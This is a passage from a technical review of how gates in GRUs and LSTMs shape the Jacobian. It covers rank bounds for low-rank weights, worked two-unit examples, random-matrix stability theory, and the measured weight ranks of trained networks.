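| $(I-Z_t)D_tW_hH_tW_r$ | movement of the reset gates | its update gate is 1 or its tanh is flat |
| $G_tW_z$ | movement of the update gate | its old value equals its candidate, or its update gate is 0 or 1 |

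The first term is the carry term, and the other three form the coupling part. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, which limits the effect of gate movement. A GRU state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, so the entries of $G_t$ are at most 1/2 in size and those of $H_t$ at most 1/4. Livi uses the same limit on the slope to treat such terms as small corrections. This is reasonable when the gate weights are moderate, but large entries in $W_z$ can offset the small slope.

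### How many directions, and which ones

Suppose now that all three matrices have low rank: $W_h = M_hN_h^{\mathsf T}$ with rank $r_h$, $W_z = M_zN_z^{\mathsf T}$ with rank $r_z$, and $W_r = M_rN_r^{\mathsf T}$ with rank $r_r$. (These ranks are fixed whole numbers, unlike the reset gate $r_t$.) The coupling part is

$$C_t = \underbrace{(I-Z_t)D_tM_h}_{r_h\ \text{columns}}\; N_h^{\mathsf T}(R_t + H_tW_r) \;+\; \underbrace{G_tM_z}_{r_z\ \text{columns}}\; N_z^{\mathsf T}.$$

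Its rank is therefore at most $r_h + r_z$ for any state and input. The reset gate does not raise this bound, even if $W_r$ has full rank, because both of the gate's contributions are multiplied on the left by $W_h$. This restricts them to the same $r_h$ directions as the rest of the candidate's input.

The reset gate changes which disturbances reach the candidate. In the candidate's part of $C_t$, the row space is the span of $(R_t + W_r^{\mathsf T}H_t)N_h$ instead of $N_h$, so it changes with the input and the state. For example, in a network of two units at state zero with $W_h = mn^{\mathsf T}$, $m=(1,1)$ and $n=(1,-1)$, equal disturbances to the two units cancel if both reset gates are 1. If the gates are 1 and 0.5, the effective $n$ becomes $(1,-0.5)$, and disturbances cancel only when the one to unit 2 is twice the one to unit 1.

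The column space also changes, because the update gates and slopes rescale the rows of $M_h$ and $M_z$. In ordinary low-rank networks, at least one of the row and column spaces stays fixed, but in this GRU only the part of the row space that comes from $N_z$ does.

The bound changes if the reset gate acts after $W_h$, the order that PyTorch's *GRU* uses for efficiency and that the documentation page Posit's *layer gru* lists as the default in Keras. The candidate then contributes

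$$(I-Z_t)D_t\bigl(R_tW_h + H'_tW_r\bigr),$$

where $H'_t$ is again a diagonal matrix, now built from $W_hh_{t-1}$ plus an offset instead of from $h_{t-1}$. Since $W_r$ no longer stands behind $W_h$, the bound rises to $r_h+r_r+r_z$. In return, all three matrices act directly on the disturbance, so the row space at each step lies within the fixed span of $N_h$, $N_r$ and $N_z$. In the two-unit example, equal pushes cancel at that step whatever the reset gates do. An efficiency choice thus makes one-step predictions from the weights somewhat easier.

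In either version, the carry term keeps the rank of the whole Jacobian high, as it does in a leaky network. $Z_t$ has full rank because the gates never reach zero, and adding a matrix of rank $k$ can lower that rank by at most $k$. With 128 units and $r_h=r_z=2$, the Jacobian of the original GRU has rank at least 124. The update gate values bound most of its singular values from above and below. For example, the tenth largest singular value must lie between the sixth and the fourteenth largest gate values.

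### The LSTM's two kinds of state

An LSTM's Jacobian has four blocks, because both the cell state and the hidden state can be disturbed and both can respond. Write $\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_ch_{t-1}+V_cx_t+b_c)$ for the new content. The weights reach the cell state through

$$A_t = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(c_{t-1}\odot f_t\odot(1-f_t)\bigr)W_f + \mathrm{diag}\bigl(\tilde c_t\odot i_t\odot(1-i_t)\bigr)W_i + \mathrm{diag}\bigl(i_t\odot(1-\tilde c_t^2)\bigr)W_c.$$

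The first term arises because a disturbance of $h_{t-1}$ moves the forget gate, the second because it moves the input gate, and the third because it changes the new content. With the cell state listed first, the full Jacobian is

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} F_t & A_t \\ E_tF_t & E_tA_t + Q_tW_o \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $F_t$ holds the forget gates. The diagonal matrix $E_t$ has entries $o_t\odot(1-\tanh^2c_t)$ and converts a change in a unit's cell state into a change in its hidden state. The diagonal matrix $Q_t$ has entries $\tanh(c_t)\odot o_t\odot(1-o_t)$ and accounts for changes in the output gate.

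The left half of the matrix is the carry term, which contains no weights and describes how each cell's old value affects its new value and its own hidden state. The right half is the coupling part, where all four weight matrices act directly on the disturbance of $h_{t-1}$. Its rank is therefore at most $r_f+r_i+r_c+r_o$, the sum of the four weight ranks. Its row space at each step stays within a fixed span, as in PyTorch's GRU, but its column space changes.

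A disturbance of the cell state alone cannot spread between units at the first step. It changes each unit's own hidden state, and the weights transmit that change to other units one step later. By then the factors in $E_tF_t$ have rescaled the disturbance differently for each unit, so the row space for disturbances of the cell state is not fixed over two steps.

The forget-gate term can also become much larger than any term in a GRU, because a cell's value is not confined to the range from −1 to 1. If a cell has a value of 20 and its forget gate is at 0.99, the term multiplies that unit's row of $W_f$ by about 0.2. If the input then lowers the gate to 0.5, the factor rises to 5. The disturbance would at first stay mostly inside the cell, because the cell's value is still about 10 and tanh is nearly flat there. It would noticeably affect other units only after the value had fallen further.

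The LSTM's full Jacobian does not have nearly full rank, unlike the GRU's. Subtracting $E_t$ times the upper blocks from the lower ones leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} F_t & A_t \\ 0 & Q_tW_o\end{pmatrix},$$

so the rank is at most $d + r_o$ out of a possible $2d$. The old hidden state affects the future only through the weights, and once the new cell state is known, the new hidden state depends on nothing else but the output gate. In the special case $W_o=0$, Can and colleagues note that at least $d$ of the $2d$ eigenvalues are exactly zero.

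Özalp, Margazoglou and Magri (2023) trained LSTMs to reproduce the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts, from 32 of its 128 variables. They then multiplied the networks' Jacobians step by step along a trajectory to obtain the Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The leading 29 exponents closely matched those of the equation, and the largest was off by 3.7% or 0.2%, depending on the training method.

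Those networks ran on their own predictions, which can raise the rank bound. When a network's output becomes its next input, each recurrent matrix $W$ gains a term $VB$, where $B$ maps the hidden state to the variables fed back and $V$ contains the input weights for those variables. All four matrices share the same $B$, so feeding back 32 variables raises the bound by at most 32. Low-rank recurrent weights alone would therefore not guarantee a low-rank coupling part in such a forecasting network.

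Although the carry term dominates the rank, the coupling part still matters, at least for learning. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) tested a 64-unit LSTM that had to adapt while running to a change in the frequency of a sine wave. The path through the cell state was not enough by itself, and the network also needed error signals that passed between units through the gates. A sparse selection of those signals was sufficient, although the same test on a chaotic signal was inconclusive.

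### Over many steps

For a leaky network, the extra part of the Jacobian product never exceeds rank $r$, however many steps one takes. For a GRU the corresponding bound grows with time. Write each Jacobian as $J_t = Z_t + C_t$, with carry term $Z_t$ and coupling part $C_t$. For two steps,

$$J_2J_1 - Z_2Z_1 = J_2(J_1-Z_1) + (J_2-Z_2)Z_1 = J_2C_1 + C_2Z_1.$$

The same trick works for any number of steps $T$. Replace the Jacobians by carry terms one at a time, starting with the earliest, and add up the differences. All the intermediate products cancel, which leaves

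$$J_T\cdots J_1 - Z_T\cdots Z_1 = \sum_{s=1}^{T} J_T\cdots J_{s+1}\,C_s\,Z_{s-1}\cdots Z_1.$$

Each term contains one factor $C_s$, so its rank is at most $r_h+r_z$. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, and the whole difference therefore has rank at most

$$T(r_h+r_z).$$

The formula sorts the possible routes by the step at which the disturbance first passes through the weights. In term $s$, the units only carry the disturbance until step $s$, and after that it may take any route. The formula is exact, whereas *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a related approximation that allows only one passage through the coupling part and applies the carry term at every other step. In 75 trained networks, the approximation ranked time lags by the strength of their influence in almost exactly the same order as the full product. That comparison used quantities for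 single units, so it does not show that the approximation also captures spread between units.

With 128 units and $r_h=r_z=2$, the bound is 4 after one step and 40 after ten. After ten steps, the network has therefore only carried at least 88 independent disturbances, though identifying them requires the gate values. After 32 steps the bound reaches 128 and is no longer informative. In an LSTM with 128 units and four matrices of rank 2, the difference gains up to eight directions per step. Its rank can never exceed 130, because all its columns lie in the column space of the last Jacobian, so the bound stops being informative at step 17.

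Why does a leaky network escape this growth? In term $s$, the weights act on a disturbance that the carry terms have already rescaled. For a rank-one matrix $mn^{\mathsf T}$ without a reset gate, the network at step $s$ responds to the original disturbance along

$$n\odot z_1\odot z_2\odot\cdots\odot z_{s-1}.$$

If all units have the same gate value, this is just a shorter copy of $n$, and later steps add no new direction. If the values differ, the vector turns. Take three units with $n=(1,1,1)$ and gates that stay at $(0.9, 0.5, 0.1)$. The first three steps give

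$$(1,\ 1,\ 1), \qquad (0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.1), \qquad (0.81,\ 0.25,\ 0.01).$$

These vectors are linearly independent, so no nonzero disturbance of the three units is perpendicular to all of them. The rank-one matrix maps a two-dimensional set of disturbances to zero at each step, but no nonzero disturbance is mapped to zero at all three steps.

The gates in this example never change, so differences between units are enough to break the leaky network's guarantee. Someone who knew the three gate values could still work out everything in advance. A real GRU computes its gates from the input and the state, so we cannot know how the vectors turn without knowing both.

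The growth in rank also does not measure how large a disturbance is along each direction. Livi found that the ten strongest directions usually held nearly all the energy of long Jacobian products, so a bound that allows 128 directions does not mean that a network uses them equally.

### One gate for all units or one for each

Whether a static low-rank prediction still holds therefore depends mainly on how the units share their gates. Livi derives Jacobians for three networks that differ only in how they share gates. None has a reset gate, and all have low-rank candidate weights $W=MN^{\mathsf T}$ inside the tanh. In the table below, a disturbance is silent if the carry term alone determines how it evolves.

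| Gate | One-step Jacobian | Disturbances that are always silent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant leak | $\beta I + (1-\beta)D_tW$ | those perpendicular to the columns of $N$ |
| One gate for the network | $z_tI + (1-z_t)D_tW + z_t(1-z_t)(h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t)w_z^{\mathsf T}$ | those perpendicular to the columns of $N$ and to $w_z$ |
| One gate per unit | $Z_t + (I-Z_t)D_tW + G_tW_z$ | in general none |

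In the second network, $z_t$ is a single number, $\sigma(w_z\cdot h_{t-1}+v_z\cdot x_t+b_z)$. A disturbance that changes this gate affects every unit, which adds a rank-one term to the Jacobian. The term's column factor, $h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t$, changes at every step, but its row factor is always $w_z$. Every Jacobian is therefore a multiple of the identity plus a matrix whose rows are combinations of the same $r+1$ vectors, the rows of $N^{\mathsf T}$ and $w_z$. The proof for leaky networks still holds with these vectors in place of the rows of $N^{\mathsf T}$. After $T$ steps, the only change to a silent disturbance is that it has shrunk by the factor $z_1z_2\cdots z_T$.

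With gates, the prediction is only partly static. The weights determine which disturbances are silent, but the input affects how quickly they fade. Even the static part depends on the weights being inside the tanh. If they are outside, the weights instead confine the spread of a disturbance to the column space of $M$. This holds only if the gate depends on the input alone. Otherwise, the changing column $h_{t-1}-\tilde h_t$ adds a new direction at every step.

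With one gate per unit, $Z_t$ is a diagonal matrix with unequal entries. Livi points out that it does not commute with the weights, so one can no longer move all the gates to one side of the product. He also describes the gate term $G_tW_z$ as having full rank, but this holds only if $W_z$ has full rank. With low-rank gate weights, the term has rank at most $r_z$. The static prediction still fails in that case, because the unequal carry term is enough to rotate the row space.

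Some disturbances remain silent even with gates. If a unit's rows of $N$ and $N_z$ contain only zeros, no other unit or gate responds to it, and a disturbance to that unit fades on its own whatever the gates do. The 100 units that Dinc and colleagues added to their memory network were of this kind until they added random connections.

In an intermediate case, the units form $g$ groups, each with one shared gate that only the input controls. The carry term rescales each group as a whole, so a disturbance is permanently silent if it is perpendicular to the columns of $N$ within each group separately. This leaves at least $d-gr$ permanently silent dimensions. With 128 units, rank 2 and four groups, that is at least 120 dimensions. With 64 groups, the lower bound falls to zero.

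### A two-unit example

The smallest example of the failure needs only two units. Let the network be at the origin, with candidate weights $m=(1,1)$ and $n=(1,-1)$. Both tanh slopes are 1, both reset gates are 1, and the input alone controls the update gates. The Jacobian is

$$J = Z + (I-Z)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now disturb both units equally, by a small multiple of $(1,1)$. Since $n\cdot(1,1)=0$, the disturbance should be silent if one goes by $W_h$ alone.

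If the input sets both gates to 0.5, the disturbance becomes $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ after one step and $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ after two. Its two components stay equal, so the weights have no effect on it and it only decays.

Suppose instead that the input sets the gates to 0.9 and 0.1. At the first step the weights still contribute nothing, and the carry term gives $(0.9,\ 0.1)$. The disturbance now differs between the units, and $n\cdot(0.9,\ 0.1)=0.8$. At the second step the carry term gives $(0.81,\ 0.01)$ and the coupling part adds $0.8\times(0.1,\ 0.9)=(0.08,\ 0.72)$. The result is $(0.89,\ 0.73)$, with nearly all of the disturbance in unit 2 coming through the weights.

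The effect lasts. If each input stays on for ten steps, the results are

| Update gates | Full network | Carry term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.001, 0.001) | (0.001, 0.001) |
| 0.9, 0.1 | (0.57, 0.32) | (0.35, 0.00) |

Swapping the two gates while keeping the weights and initial disturbance the same changes the sign of the effect on unit 1. With gates of 0.1 and 0.9, the disturbance goes from $(1,1)$ to $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ and then to $(-0.71,\ 0.73)$.

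Balancing the gates over time is not enough either. If the two units have gates of 0.9 and 0.1 at the first step and 0.1 and 0.9 at the second, the carry terms multiply both units by the same factor, 0.09, over the two steps. The disturbance still ends at $(0.81,\ 0.17)$, because the units were unequal between the steps and the weights acted on the difference.

In the example, the same disturbance vanishes under one input and spreads under another. This difference doesn't depend on gate weights, since the input alone sets the gates, or on the slope of tanh, which stays at 1. In a leaky network with slopes fixed at 1, the weights and the leak rate fully determine how a disturbance evolves, whatever the input.

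### When the prediction nearly holds

Real gates are rarely exactly equal, so the useful question is how much inequality a static prediction can tolerate. Take a disturbance with $N^{\mathsf T}\delta=0$. After one step of carrying, the weights respond to $N^{\mathsf T}Z\delta$. Subtracting the same number $a$ from every gate changes nothing, since $N^{\mathsf T}a\delta=0$, and therefore

$$N^{\mathsf T}Z\delta = N^{\mathsf T}(Z-aI)\,\delta.$$

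If $a$ is halfway between the largest and smallest gate values, the response is at most the product of half the range of the gates, the largest singular value of $N$, and the size of $\delta$. In the two-unit example, gates of 0.51 and 0.49 would add about 0.01 to each unit at the second step, where the carry term leaves about 0.25. The static prediction would therefore be a good approximation for two steps.

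Small differences between gate values compound over time. After 100 steps, a gate of 0.99 leaves nearly three times as much of a disturbance as a gate of 0.98. The tolerance is therefore tightest for long memories, which are what gates are meant to provide.

In a large network, the differences may partly average out. If the gate values are unrelated to the entries of $N$ and $\delta$, the contributions to $N^{\mathsf T}Z\delta$ have random signs, and a typical response is smaller than the worst case by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. With 1,000 units, a typical response is about 3% of the worst case. However, training adjusts the gates and the candidate weights together, so there is little reason to expect them to be unrelated afterward.

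Gates close to 0 or 1 nearly eliminate the term $G_tW_z$, because a saturated gate barely responds to its input, but they don't necessarily help overall. If all the update gates are near 0, the carry term nearly disappears and the GRU behaves like a plain network, apart from the reset gate. If some are near 0 and others near 1, the range of the gates is close to its maximum, which is the worst case for the carry term. The reset gates also have to be nearly equal, unless the network applies them after $W_h$.

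The prediction also gains some ground where the network is at rest under a constant input. The old state then equals the candidate, so $G_t=0$ and the update gate's weights drop out of the Jacobian. Moreover, every resting state has the form

$$h = \tanh(M_h\kappa + V_hx + b_h)$$

for some list $\kappa$ of $r_h$ numbers. For a given input, all the resting states of a GRU therefore lie on a surface with at most $r_h$ dimensions, which one can calculate from the weights and the input without knowing any gate value. A disturbance that persists forever without growing or shrinking must satisfy $J\delta=\delta$, and this requires $\delta$ to lie in the column space of $D_tM_h$, so there are at most $r_h$ independent disturbances of this kind. In an LSTM, the gates also affect where the cells come to rest, and the corresponding limit is the sum of the four weight ranks.

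These limits apply only to disturbances that last forever. An update gate of 0.999 still keeps 90% of a disturbance after 100 steps, and a GRU can do this in as many directions as it has units, whatever the rank of its weights. In practice, the bounds are also all useful only to the extent that the weights have low rank. In the GRUs and LSTMs that Gu and colleagues trained, even the individual gate matrices had 99% energy ranks close to the number of units.

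## Theory of large random gated networks

Physicists have worked out how gates shape the Jacobian when a network is large and its weights are random. In these networks, the weights alone do not determine whether a disturbance grows, because a constant input to the gates can make the same resting state stable or unstable. The theory is less informative about low-rank weights, since for GRUs and LSTMs it assumes full-rank matrices with independent entries.

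### How the theory works

Can et al. draw each entry of $W_h$ independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $a_h^2/d$, so $a_h$ measures how strong the weights are. The gate matrices have their own strengths, $a_z$ and $a_r$ in a GRU.

The theory mostly concerns eigenvalues. If a Jacobian rescales a disturbance without changing its direction, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also be complex. The disturbance then rotates, and at each step it grows or shrinks by a factor equal to the eigenvalue's modulus (its distance from zero). A resting state is stable if every eigenvalue of its Jacobian has modulus below 1. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix such as $W_h$ evenly fill a disc of radius $a_h$ around zero.

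The calculation begins with mean-field theory. Each unit's input is the sum of many small random contributions, so it behaves like Gaussian noise. One can therefore replace the $d$ units with a single typical unit driven by noise, and require the noise to have the same statistics as the activity it produces. Solving this condition gives the averages of the gates, slopes and activity. Random-matrix theory then uses these averages to find the region of the complex plane that the Jacobian's eigenvalues fill. This step treats the current state as statistically independent of the weights, even though the weights helped to produce it. In simulations with 1,000 units, the predicted boundaries closely matched the actual eigenvalues.

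For a GRU at rest, the boundary consists of the points $\lambda$ that satisfy

$$\rho^2\left\langle\frac{(1-z)^2}{|\lambda-z|^2}\right\rangle = 1,$$

where the brackets denote an average over units. The number $\rho$ depends on $a_h$, the slopes of tanh and the reset gates, but not on the update gates. At $\lambda=1$ the fraction equals 1 whatever $z$ is, so the boundary reaches 1 exactly when $\rho=1$. Can and colleagues prove that the resting state is stable if and only if $\rho<1$.

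### A disc that moves with the gates

The simplest case is a GRU at state zero, with no input to the candidate and the same gate values for all units. The old state and the candidate are both zero, so the terms for gate movement vanish from the Jacobian, and the slopes of tanh are 1. This leaves

$$J = zI + (1-z)\,r\,W_h.$$

The eigenvalues fill a disc centred at $z$ with radius $(1-z)\,r\,a_h$. Suppose that $a_h=1.5$:

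| Update gate $z$ | Reset gate $r$ | Radius | Largest modulus | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.975 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 41 |

The last column applies to the disturbance with the largest eigenvalue while it is small. All rows use the same candidate weights. The state is stable when $r\,a_h<1$, so here the reset gate determines whether disturbances grow, while the update gate affects how quickly they grow or fade.

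A constant input has the same effect on a gate as a bias. An input that reaches only the gates could therefore move the network from the first row to the last by lowering the total input to each update gate from 2.2 to −2.2 and driving the reset gates close to 1. If the input also reached the candidate, it would move the resting state away from zero and change the slopes.

In an LSTM at zero, the disc is centred at $f$ with radius $i\,o\,a_h$, and another $d$ eigenvalues are zero. The forget gate can now affect stability because $f$ and $i$ need not sum to one. With $a_h=1.5$ and $i=o=0.5$, the largest modulus is 0.875 if $f=0.5$ but 1.275 if $f=0.9$.

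### Slow directions and chaos

When the network is active, the gates differ between units, and strong gate weights push them towards 0 or 1. A unit whose update gate is near 1 contributes an eigenvalue near 1. Can and colleagues calculate the limit of infinitely strong update-gate weights, using a piecewise-linear version of tanh. In this limit, the fraction of eigenvalues equal to 1 is the fraction of update gates equal to 1, which is half if the gates have no bias. The forget gate has the same effect in an LSTM. The slow directions associated with these eigenvalues come from the carry term, so low-rank candidate weights do not limit their number.

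The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly affect the spectral radius, the largest modulus of any eigenvalue. If the weights of one of these gates grow stronger while the others stay fixed, the spectral radius eventually grows as the square root of that gate's weight strength.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, extended the analysis to activity that never settles. They used a continuous-time network with an update gate and an output gate, which scales each unit's signal to the others much as a GRU's reset gate does. In continuous time, a direction that neither grows nor fades has eigenvalue 0 instead of 1. Without biases, the zero state became unstable when the gain, which corresponds to $a_h$, exceeded 2. But if the update gates acted as on-off switches and the output gates were fixed, the network settled into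 states with no growing directions at gains up to about 6.2. In a simulation with nearly switch-like gates, the effect of an input along a slow direction lasted long after the input ended, while the effects of inputs along other directions soon faded.

Constant inputs usually reduce chaos in random networks without gates, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same in a gated network that was already chaotic. But when the recurrent weights were weaker and the output gates were strongly responsive, a constant input could make a quiet network chaotic. In another simulation, a temporary input to the update gates made a network chaotic and erased the memory it was holding in its slow directions. So a static prediction can be wrong about whether disturbances grow at all, even when the input is constant while it is on.

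### A rule for the critical gain

How strong can random weights be before the zero state becomes unstable? Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a rule that needs only the gate biases. They give all the recurrent matrices the same strength $g$, which therefore plays the role of $a_h$, and let the biases differ between units. With no input and no candidate bias, the critical gain $g_c$ satisfies

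$$\text{GRU: } \frac{1}{g_c^2} = \langle r^2\rangle, \qquad \text{LSTM: } \frac{1}{g_c^2} = \left\langle \frac{i^2o^2}{(1-f)^2}\right\rangle,$$

with the gates taken at state zero. If all the biases are zero, every gate is 0.5 and both formulas give $g_c=2$.

Fioratti and colleagues checked the rule by simulating networks and estimating the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when small disturbances grow on average. It crossed zero at a gain of about 2 in both architectures. The rule also agreed closely with simulations in which the gate biases were random. As the biases of a GRU spread out, more reset gates lie near 0 or 1, and $\langle r^2\rangle$ rises from 1/4 towards 1/2. The critical gain therefore falls from 2 towards about 1.41. A GRU with a gain of 1.7 can be on either side of the transition, depending on its reset-gate biases.

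The update gate again has no effect on the critical gain of the GRU. The same would be true of an LSTM's input and forget gates if $i=1-f$ for every unit. Chrono initialisation, a common way of setting LSTM biases before training, ensures this. The critical gain then depends only on the output gates, however long the time scales that the forget gates create.

Fioratti and colleagues also used random LSTMs to forecast a chaotic time series, training only a linear readout. Forecasts were best at a gain slightly above $g_c$. They attribute the shift to the input, which the rule leaves out and which tends to suppress chaos.

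The rule tests only whether the zero state is stable, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that chaotic activity can coexist with a stable zero state for gains between about 1.63 and 2 if the output gates respond strongly enough. The networks of Fioratti and colleagues probably stayed out of this regime because all their matrices shared one gain. Near a gain of 2, their gate weights also had a strength of about 2, below the threshold of about 3.5 in the continuous-time model. If each gate had its own gain, a stable zero state would be weaker evidence that disturbances die out.

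### Frozen units

If an update gate reaches exactly 1, its unit stops changing. Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks*, studied what this does to a Hopfield-type memory network. The network stores $P$ patterns, so its weight matrix has rank at most $P$. Each unit also has a gate that receives random connections from all the units and scales how fast its own unit changes.

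With hard gates, which are either fully open or fully closed, each frozen unit adds an eigenvalue that corresponds to exactly 1 in discrete time. The unit's row of the coupling part is zero, because network activity cannot change its value, but its column is not. A displacement of a frozen unit therefore never fades and acts on the active units as a constant input. If the active units are stable and no gate switches, they settle at slightly different values. The resting states therefore form continuous sheets with as many dimensions as there are frozen units, even if the weights have rank 2.

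Goto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two patterns in a network of 1,000 units. Without gating, the network always ended in one of four states, each matching a pattern or its mirror image. With hard gates and the same patterns, the end state varied continuously with the starting state, and two starting states that had led to the same pattern without gating now led to different end states.

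In other simulations, the network stored 400 patterns, about three times as many as it could retrieve without gating. With hard gates, it still ended in states that resembled the requested pattern. A rank of 400 out of 1,000 is not low, but the network is still related to low-rank theory. *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks* (2021) shows that in a related memory network without gates, the pattern being retrieved acts as a low-rank term and the other patterns act as random connections.

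The sheets exist only if gates close completely. Otherwise the resting states are exactly those of the ungated network. Goto and colleagues also prove that, because the pattern weights are symmetric, the gates cannot change which of these states are stable. The weights determine where the network can rest and whether it returns there after a small push, so the static prediction does well here. The gates change only how long the return takes. A GRU has no such guarantee, since its weights need not be symmetric and its reset gates can also move the resting states.

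### What changes when the weights have low rank

We can work out part of the low-rank case directly. Take a GRU at state zero with rank-one candidate weights $mn^{\mathsf T}$, and let the gates differ between units. From the Jacobian, any eigenvalue $\lambda$ that does not coincide with a gate value must satisfy

$$\sum_i n_i m_i r_i\,\frac{1-z_i}{\lambda-z_i} = 1.$$

This resembles the boundary formula for random weights, and the update gates again cancel at $\lambda=1$. But the terms $n_im_i$ can be positive or negative, so it matters which units have open reset gates. Let $m=(1,1)$ and $n=(2,-0.5)$, with both update gates at 0.5. The two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the one shown here:

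| Reset gates | $\sum_i n_im_ir_i$ | Other eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.375 |

The last two rows have the same average of $r^2$, so a rule like that of Fioratti and colleagues would predict the same stability for both, but the state is unstable in one and stable in the other. Averages over gates are enough for large random networks because no unit has a particular role, whereas low-rank weights give each unit one.

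The update gate can sometimes determine stability. Suppose all units share the same gates, with the reset gates at 1, and $n\cdot m=-1.5$. The eigenvalue $z-1.5(1-z)$ is 0.75 when the update gate $z$ is 0.9, but −1.25 when $z=0.1$. In the second case, a disturbance changes sign at every step and grows. The update gate cannot determine stability with the random weights above, because their eigenvalues fill a disc whose rightmost point is always the first to leave the stable region.

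A general theory would need to describe how each unit's gates relate to its entries in $M$ and $N$. For networks without gates, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic track the activity along the low-rank directions, assuming that the random part of the weights is uncorrelated with the low-rank part. Goto and colleagues similarly use mean-field equations to track how closely the activity of their gated memory network matches the requested pattern, treating the other stored patterns as noise. But the connections to the gates in their network are random and independent of the patterns, so the theory does not cover gates that training has matched to the low-rank weights. A literature search found no comparable theory for GRUs or LSTMs with low-rank weights, though one may exist.

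Eigenvalues also do not fully describe how disturbances spread. They give the long-run rate of growth around a resting state, but the size and direction of the response after a few steps also depend on the singular values and singular vectors. Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, analysed a simplified network with only an update gate. Can and colleagues note that this work deals with singular values but assumes new, independent weights at every step. Such a network has no fixed row space, so the theory cannot be used to test a prediction based on one.

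The eigenvalue theory also covers little beyond zero or constant input, and a changing input can reverse its verdict. Take two units that excite each other, with

$$W_h = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 4\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If these were the only connections in a larger network, the weights would have rank 2. Keep the state at zero and both update gates at 0.5, and let the input open one reset gate fully while closing the other. The Jacobian is then one of

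$$J_a=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_b=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

depending on which gate is open. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so under either input alone every disturbance eventually fades. If the input alternates between the two, a push of 0.01 to unit 2 becomes (0.02, 0.005) after one step and (0.01, 0.0425) after two. From then on it grows about 4.5-fold every two steps, until it is large enough for tanh to flatten.

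## Whether trained LSTMs and GRUs have low-rank weights

A static low-rank prediction requires low-rank weights, which ordinary training does not seem to produce in gated networks. The GRUs and LSTMs that Gu and colleagues trained had weights of nearly full rank, roughly as expected if much of the random starting weights remained. The change made by training can have low rank, but the network uses the sum of that change and the starting weights. For now, the prediction applies mainly to gated networks deliberately given low-rank weights, which do well at many tasks.

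### Networks that track an angle

In Gu and colleagues' main task, a network receives a starting angle and then a changing angular velocity for 256 steps. At every step it has to output the sine and cosine of the current angle. They trained GRUs and LSTMs with 64, 128 and 256 units, using five random seeds for each design and adding noise to the state during training. They drew the initial recurrent weights independently from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$.

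They compared these networks with one that uses divisive normalization, an operation common in the cortex, in which the pooled activity of other neurons divides a neuron's input. At 256 units, the 99% energy rank of the joined recurrent matrices was about 240 for the GRUs and 244 for the LSTMs, but 35 to 38 for the divisive network.

A second task required the networks to remember an angle through 50 to 400 steps without input and report it after a cue. The gated networks failed at it with all three learning rates tested. LSTMs with the rectifier in place of tanh were too unstable to train. The ranks therefore come only from tasks in which the input keeps updating the memory, not from any task that requires holding a memory without input.

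Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to gated networks tending to settle into a few separate states instead of a continuous ring of states. The initial biases may also have contributed, because they set the update and forget gates to about 0.73. At that value, the carry term alone keeps less than a millionth of a unit's old value after 50 steps.

### What a random matrix would score

A rank of 240 out of 256 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives an estimate of the 99% energy rank before training:

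| Units | Random, GRU shape | Trained GRUs (tanh) | Random, LSTM shape | Trained LSTMs | Trained divisive networks (tanh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62 | 60.0 | 62 | 61.0 | 17.2 |
| 128 | 123 | 120.6 | 124 | 122.0 | 22.6 |
| 256 | 245 | 240.2 | 248 | 244.0 | 35.4 |

The trained gated networks score almost the same as random matrices. LSTMs of the same size all had exactly the same rank, regardless of seed, and random matrices of the same size also have nearly the same singular values.

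These figures show that no small set of directions holds nearly all the energy of the weights, but training could still have added a strong low-rank structure to the random initial weights. If training added just five directions to the random weights of a 256-unit GRU, each with a singular value three times the largest random one, the energy rank would fall only from 245 to about 241, which is close to the measured value. Many other changes would give the same number, so the measurement is weak evidence about what training did.

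The baseline is lower for a single gate matrix, about 198 at 256 units, because square random matrices have more small singular values. This is the figure to compare with the near-full ranks that Gu and colleagues found for individual gate matrices, and even a rank of 200 would be typical of an untrained matrix.

The divisive network's low rank should also be compared with its rank before training. All its recurrent weights are positive, and with 256 units they start close to 1/256. If the spread Gu and colleagues report for the starting weights is a standard deviation, the component of the matrix with all entries equal holds 99.6% of the energy. In that case, the network starts with an energy rank of 1, and training raises it to about 36. Gu and colleagues argue that division keeps the rank low by shrinking the weight updates of highly active units. But when they replaced division with subtraction,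 the rank rose only to about 52, still far below that of the gated networks. In ORGaNICs, another network with divisive normalization, rank grew in proportion to network size. Most of the gap between the divisive network and the GRUs and LSTMs therefore probably has a cause other than division, and the positive weights are an obvious candidate.

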